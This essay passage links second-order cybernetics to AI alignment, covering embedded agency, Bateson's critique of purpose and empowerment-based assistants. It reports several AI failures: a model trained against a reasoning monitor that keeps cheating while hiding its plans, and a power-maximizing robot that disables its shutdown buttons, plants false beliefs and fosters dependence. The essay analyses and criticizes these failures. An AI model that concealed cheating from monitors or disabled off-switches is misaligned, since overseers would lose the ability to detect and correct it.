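*Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), by the physicist David Wolpert, extends this reasoning to anything that predicts, observes, remembers or controls. Wolpert defines a device by the question someone puts to it and the answer it gives, and assumes nothing about how it works. He shows that no two devices can each predict the other without fail, as long as nothing prevents people from questioning both at once. Suppose Ann has to answer "Will Bob say yes?" while Bob has to answer "Will Ann say no?" Ann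 is right only if they give the same answer, and Bob is right only if they give different answers, so they can't both be right, however much they know about physics.

This result rules out perfect prediction, but Ann and Bob may still predict each other correctly on every question that anyone cares about. It also confirms that a predictor inside the world has limits that one outside it would not have, which von Foerster believed but didn't prove.

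### The four problems of embedded agency

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant divide the difficulties of being part of the world into four problems.

In decision theory, an agent usually chooses by comparing what would happen if it took each action. This becomes hard when the agent can reason about its own program. Suppose such an agent can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs of what each choice would bring. If it found a proof that taking $10 would leave it with nothing, it would take the $5. The statement "if I take $10, I get nothing" would then count as true in logic because the agent doesn't take the $10. Löb's theorem, a result about systems that reason about their own proofs, implies that an agent built in a certain way will find such a proof and take the $5.

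Von Foerster wrote that whenever he acts, he changes himself as well as the universe. This stance fits the problem of embedded agency, but it gives an agent no way to compare taking $5 with taking $10. Nobody has a fully satisfactory answer yet.

**Embedded world-models.** An agent has to fit its model of the world into a small part of that world. The world may also contain other agents that are modelling the agent. Bayesian learning normally assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every computable world. But AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of those worlds contains another AIXI.

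In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way round this called a reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program is likely to print, even if the program consults the same device. The contrary program doesn't defeat it, because the oracle may answer at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Suppose the question is whether the contrary program will print 1 with probability above one half. The oracle says yes half the time, the program then prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such an oracle exists mathematically, though no computer can implement one. Agents with access to it can consider correct hypotheses about one another.

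Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, runs on an ordinary computer, though far too slowly to be practical. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. One such statement might say that its own price will be below 0.7 on a certain day. If the price that day were clearly lower, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying; if it were clearly higher, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.7 for statements about later and later days. In the same way, the system comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, but this is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long it takes.

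In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues extended the theory behind AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If an agent expects the other to match its choice with probability c, it expects 3c points from cooperating and c + 5(1 − c) from defecting. Cooperating is better when c is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that treated its choice as unrelated to the other's would always defect. The theory describes ideal agents, so it doesn't show that today's systems reason like this.

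Von Foerster raised the question of the embedded observer in second-order cybernetics when he asked for a theory that includes the theorist. The field also produced one formal result, a calculus published in 1975 by the biologist Francisco Varela that gives self-contradictory expressions a third value besides true and false. Von Foerster counted it among the pillars of a theory of the observer. The third value prevents a contradiction but, unlike a probability of one half, it doesn't tell an agent how to bet. The technical answers of the last ten years come from logic, game theory and the theory of computation.

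An agent faces the problem of robust delegation when it has to hand its goals to something it can't fully check, such as a more capable successor. People are in this position with AI. An agent that trusts only proofs has trouble even with a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because by Löb's theorem a consistent proof system can't show in general that whatever it proves is true. Logical induction eases this by replacing proof with a high degree of trust in later beliefs. The off-switch game covers the part of the problem where the person keeps the final decision. Pask's distinction is useful for asking whose purpose the successor serves, but neither he nor von Foerster worked out how to verify the answer.

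**Subsystem alignment.** Parts of an agent may work towards goals that the whole doesn't share. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, yet it produced people who use contraceptives. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could similarly produce a model that pursues a goal of its own. Kenton and colleagues argue that the training process usually counts as an agent and the trained policy usually doesn't, since a policy can't adapt once training has ended. A language model may be an exception because it can adapt without any change to its weights, for example by pressing the other button when a user tells it that two buttons have swapped functions. On this problem, second-order cybernetics offers only the view that a system's parts and makers may have purposes too. Bateson's worry about companies that maximize for themselves inside a society is closer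 to the problem, but it belongs to first-order cybernetics.

### What "second-order" means in recent AI papers

Some AI researchers now use "second-order" without including von Foerster's idea that observers shape what they observe. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) credit him with this idea, but they define a second-order regulator as one that examines another regulator's record and chooses new rules for it. For a language-model agent, this could mean noticing that the agent has repeated the same action many times and changing the agent's approach. This is useful engineering, but the definition would also cover a supervisor who resets a thermostat after reading its log.

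In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, Mick Ashby deliberately drops the observer, objecting that the term leaves out why anyone is observing. A butcher and a neurologist both need a model of a pig's brain, but they need very different ones. He would call a regulator second-order if it has a model of itself, like a robot that detects that one of its arms has failed and carries on with the other. He is right that specifying a purpose makes the idea of an observer more precise. But he bases the need for models on Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, which proves much less than that.

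The same monitor can be both a regulator of a regulator and an observer inside the system. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning for signs that it was planning to cheat on programming tasks. This worked well until they also used the monitor's verdicts to train the other model. With enough of this training, the other model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans. By Wang and colleagues' definition, the monitor became a second-order regulator when its verdicts began to change the other model. Von Foerster's definition draws attention to how that influence made the cheating harder for the monitor to detect. A developer can preserve the ability to detect cheating by keeping at least one monitor out of training altogether.

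## What the critics proposed instead of purposive control

Keeping a monitor out of training repairs only one feedback loop, whereas Bateson wanted to change how people think. He ended both his London lecture and his position paper by suggesting where that change might come from.

### Humility, love and art

In London, Bateson began with humility, which he presented as part of a scientific outlook rather than a moral duty. If people are only parts of larger systems, then believing that they command those systems is a factual mistake. He then turned to dreams, art, poetry and the best of religion, which he thought engage more of the mind than conscious planning does. A painter may intend to sell a picture, but has to set that plan aside while painting it. Bateson doubted that psychedelic drugs could do the same, because they release unconscious material and so only replace one partial view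 of the self with another. He wanted people to combine the two views.

Bateson's position paper puts love first among its alternatives to purposive control. He borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between treating another being as "Thou" and treating it as "It", and suggested that a person could also treat a society or an ecosystem as "Thou". The arts and humanities come next, then contact with animals and nature, which he said may sometimes lead to wisdom. He also mentions religion, but only in a three-word sentence.

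Bateson told New York's planners that a society should stabilize the basic principles it depends on through education and the formation of character, and that law is the wrong tool for this. He admitted that education and character formation were then the parts of society in the greatest turmoil.

He gave no evidence that any of these remedies helps people notice the loops around them. Goebbels, his own example of a deluded controller, had a doctorate in literature and had published a novel. This shows that art isn't enough, though one case can't refute the claim that art sometimes widens attention.

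### Is correcting purpose also a purpose?

The position paper says that the narrow purposive view may need to be "somehow corrected". But anyone who sets out to correct it has a purpose. Bateson warned about plans of this form, in which someone reasons that wisdom is desirable and art leads to wisdom, and so takes up painting.

This objection doesn't show that the remedies fail. Trying to fall asleep usually makes it harder, but a person can darken the room on purpose and then stop trying. Bateson's painter does something similar. But this reply depends on planning working well for arranging the conditions, so purpose in general can't be what needs correcting.

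Bateson's own admissions make the difficulty worse. In his January 1970 lecture, he said he didn't know how to think in the new way. He could explain it, but when he cut down a tree he still felt that a separate self was doing the cutting. He then advised his audience not to trust policy decisions by people who lacked the new habit of thought. Since he lacked it himself, the senators in Hawaii that March and the planners in New York that October had good reason, by his own rule, to ignore him. The rule is also hard to apply, because he described no way to tell who has the habit.

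In the paper for the New York planners, Bateson also accepted that an ecological planner's recommendations "must be tyrannical" in protecting flexibility. The planner has to create flexibility and then stop the city from using it up at once. Bateson thought this planner less tyrannical than most welfare planners, who tend to add more laws. But someone who keeps a city's flexibility above a minimum, against people who want to use it up, is still exercising purposive control, only over a different variable.

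Sympathetic readers have mostly kept purpose but asked people to approach it differently. Bateson's daughter, the anthropologist Mary Catherine Bateson, does not address the objection in her 1987 preface to his essays, but she calls his ideas tools and lists nuclear disarmament, ecological responsibility, education and healing among the tasks for them. She warns against applying the ideas too early and hopes they will become part of the person who uses them.

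Guddemi places the remedies mainly at the level of the individual, and says there are no shortcuts. He quotes the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who held that knowledge can never replace respect in our dealings with ecosystems, because we can't learn from any model what to do in every case. Respect is a good reason to act slowly when a mistake would be permanent, but it helps less when waiting also does harm, as it would have with polio in 1988. Guddemi also cites Iain McGilchrist's account of the two halves of the brain, in which a bird uses one kind of attention to find food and a broader kind to watch for predators. But watching for predators also serves a purpose, so this account supports paying wider attention rather than acting with less purpose.

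The engineer William Powers went further, arguing in the winter 1986 issue of *Continuing the Conversation*, an American Society of Cybernetics newsletter founded in 1985 to discuss Bateson's ideas, that living things vary their actions to produce the same result. A brooding bird, for example, struggles back towards its nest whichever way you move it. Powers found purpose of this kind at every level of life, down to the enzymes that repair DNA. The body's temperature control, which Bateson admired, also counts as purposeful by the 1943 definition. If Powers is right, nobody can give up purpose. The philosopher Andrew McLaughlin, quoted in an earlier issue, took a more moderate view. He could not imagine human life without purposeful action, and thought the mistake was to treat the world as it looks to someone with a purpose as the only world there is. This is the most defensible version of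 Bateson's advice, though it makes his remedies a supplement to purposive control rather than a replacement.

### What a designer could use

Love and art don't settle any design decision. Bateson doesn't explain how a company could tell whether its engineers' time with art and nature had improved their next AI system.

Bateson's remarks on planning are more useful. He pointed out that people eat because of appetite, habit and social custom as well as low blood sugar. If low blood sugar were the only trigger, a single fault could starve them. He thought engineers' products were less robust because they meet each need so directly. Applied to AI oversight, this means giving a shutdown several independent triggers, such as an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and a spending limit. If each misses one dangerous case in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one case in a thousand gets past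 all three. Engineers already call this redundancy. It fails when the triggers share a weakness, as two monitors built from the same model probably would.

Bateson also noted that an acrobat who is still learning needs a safety net, which gives him the freedom to fall. For an AI agent, the net is a test copy of the real system, where mistakes do no damage. Developers already use such copies.

Bateson preferred education to law, and AI developers face a similar choice between training general values into a model and listing rules for its behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours good judgement over strict rules but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. Rules have an advantage that Bateson did not discuss, because an overseer can easily check whether a model has deleted a file without permission but can't easily check its character.

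Bateson also asked whether the people who carry out a plan need to understand it, or whether planners may add incentives so that people do the right thing for other reasons. He answered that the ideas matter more than the plans. A model that behaves safely only because safety earns reward poses the same problem, since it may stop behaving safely when the reward stops. Alignment researchers know this danger well, and Bateson offers no method for detecting it.

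### Von Foerster's rule about choices

Von Foerster did not reject purpose either. In the interview printed with his 1991 lecture, he said the advantage of purpose is that you need to know only where you want to end up. He gave the example of his shoelaces, which he tied a little differently every time but which always ended up tied. The drawback, he said, is that people use the end to justify ugly means. He suggested asking whether the means justify the end.

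Von Foerster's own rule was "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He based it on his view that people have to choose their position on questions that nothing can settle, such as how the universe began, and are responsible for what they choose. He complained that people escape this responsibility by saying they had no choice. Giving other people more choices makes that excuse harder to use.

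The rule doesn't follow from the argument. If nothing forces my answer, I have a choice, but that doesn't mean I ought to create more choices. Von Foerster believed that ethics consists of rules people set for themselves, in the form "I shall", and that "thou shalt" comes from observers who imagine themselves outside the world. A designer who builds von Foerster's rule into a machine therefore uses it in a way von Foerster probably did not intend. Von Foerster also left open whose choices should increase and how to count them.

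### Counting choices in bits

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to count. They defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from its actions to later states of the world. Channel capacity is the most information that a channel can carry, so empowerment treats actions as messages and asks how many different messages the world can register. If A is the action and S′ the later state,

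empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)],

where H is uncertainty in bits, H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once you know the action, and the maximum is over all ways of mixing the actions.

Suppose a panel has four buttons and each leads to a different outcome. If someone presses them equally often, there are two bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing which button they pressed removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons lead to one outcome and two to another, empowerment is only 1 bit. A slot machine with one button and four equally likely prizes gives 0 bits, because the player doesn't control which prize comes out. Two buttons that each produce the other's outcome one time in ten give 0.53 bits.

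Empowerment improves on von Foerster's rule because it counts the outcomes people can bring about instead of the buttons they have. But it doesn't account for what they know. If the four buttons lose their labels, empowerment stays at 2 bits, although someone who wants a particular outcome now has only a one in four chance of getting it. It also gives every distinguishable outcome equal weight, so a choice among four mugs counts as much as a choice among four careers.

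Yuqing Du and colleagues used empowerment in 2020 to build assistants that help people without guessing their goals. Empowerment is measured as channel capacity, which is hard to compute, so they used a substitute, the variance of the states a person would end up in by acting at random (Heitzig and Potham, 2025, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*). Variance depends on how far apart the reachable states are as well as how many there are. A person who can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has a variance of 25, while one who can reach all eleven positions from 0 to 10 has a variance of 10.

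### Robots that try to give people power

Heitzig and Potham replace channel capacity with a measure based on goals. For every goal g that a person might have, let V(g) be the chance that they would achieve it if they wanted it, given what they know and how often they make mistakes. Then

power = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Four labelled buttons give a power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Without labels, each goal has a chance of 1/4, the sum is 1/4, and power is −2 bits. A robot that maximizes this measure therefore has a reason to label its buttons, and more generally to commit to responding predictably to requests. In doing so, it gives up some of its own choices to make people's choices more useful.

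In a small simulation, Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a person in a grid with a locked door between the person and their goal. The robot did not know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the method can work, but the test was easy because opening a door helps with almost any goal. The simulation also had only one person, so it did not test what happens when someone else objects.

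Their measure also shows whether more choice is always better. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. With k options, their chance of picking the one they want is 20/(k + 19).

| Options offered | Chance of getting the wanted one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.38 |

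Power peaks at 19 options, whereas a robot maximizing the 2005 measure would offer as many as it could. But 19 still seems too many, since the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. The peak is this high because the formula uses an exponent of 2, which sets how strongly the measure favours reliability. With an exponent of 10, the best menu would have two options. Someone has to choose the exponent, and the idea of increasing people's choices doesn't determine it.

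*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the general form of the measure from a list of requirements. One is that power should rise when a person's more attainable goals become easier at the expense of less attainable ones. Suppose a man has a 60 per cent chance of finding a flat near his work if he wants one, and a 40 per cent chance of finding one near his parents. If the robot changes these to 90 and 10 per cent, the sum of squares rises from 0.52 to 0.82, even though he is worse off if he wants to live near his parents.

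All possible goals must also count equally. This avoids having to decide what is good for people, but somebody still has to list the goals. If the list contains "tea in a red mug" and "tea in a blue mug" instead of "tea", a second mug increases the person's power. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals. The judgement about which choices matter would then come from the model's training.

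### Whose choices count?

A robot that simply added up everyone's options could take most of them from one person and give more to another. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to people with little power. If we leave out an adjustment for changes over time, each person with X effective options contributes −1/X to the robot's score. If Ann and Ben have two options each, the score is −1. If the robot leaves Ann with one option, and so no real choice, the score is below −1 however many options Ben gets. If he gets a million, for example, the score is −1.000001.

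Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested what happens when an assistant takes only one person's choices into account in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025). They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

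| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking someone else. The power to freeze the bystander made a large difference only for assistants trained on the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the others already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

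These rates depend on what the assistant is compared with, as impact measures do. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. It would not have counted as a loss compared with an assistant that did nothing. The grids were also so small that people could hardly avoid getting in one another's way, and the bystanders never adapted to the assistant. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often real assistants harm bystanders, but they show that increasing one person's choices can unintentionally reduce another's.

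Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Helping only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 layouts. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The method requires the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what each of them can do. A scheduling assistant in a large company might not know this.

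### When choices conflict

Some conflicts remain even when everyone counts equally. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a switch that changes the same stairway light. If Ben leaves his alone, Ann has one bit of control over the light. If he flips his at random, she has none, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever she does. Installing Ben's switch increased the number of choices but may have removed Ann's. They could agree to take turns, but von Foerster's rule doesn't require this, and keeping the agreement means giving up choices.

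The most serious conflict is between people's power to use the robot and their power to stop it. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. The robot will generally keep only the pause button working, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. It leaves the destroy button working only if it estimates that people are very unlikely to use it, and it may disable the pause button too if it estimates that it is helpful enough. They also report that the robot may give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them achieve more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable when they increase people's power overall.

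They are clearly undesirable for corrigibility. An off switch is most valuable when the robot is wrong about how much it helps, but this robot would then act on its mistaken estimate and disable the switch. The same objective also gives the robot a reason to make people dependent on it, since the more they need it, the more power they lose when it stops. Heitzig and Potham suggest countering this by making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, which would give it a reason to prepare people to manage without it. The switch needs separate protection. A designer could rank keeping it usable above increasing people's power, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks it above an agent's ordinary task.
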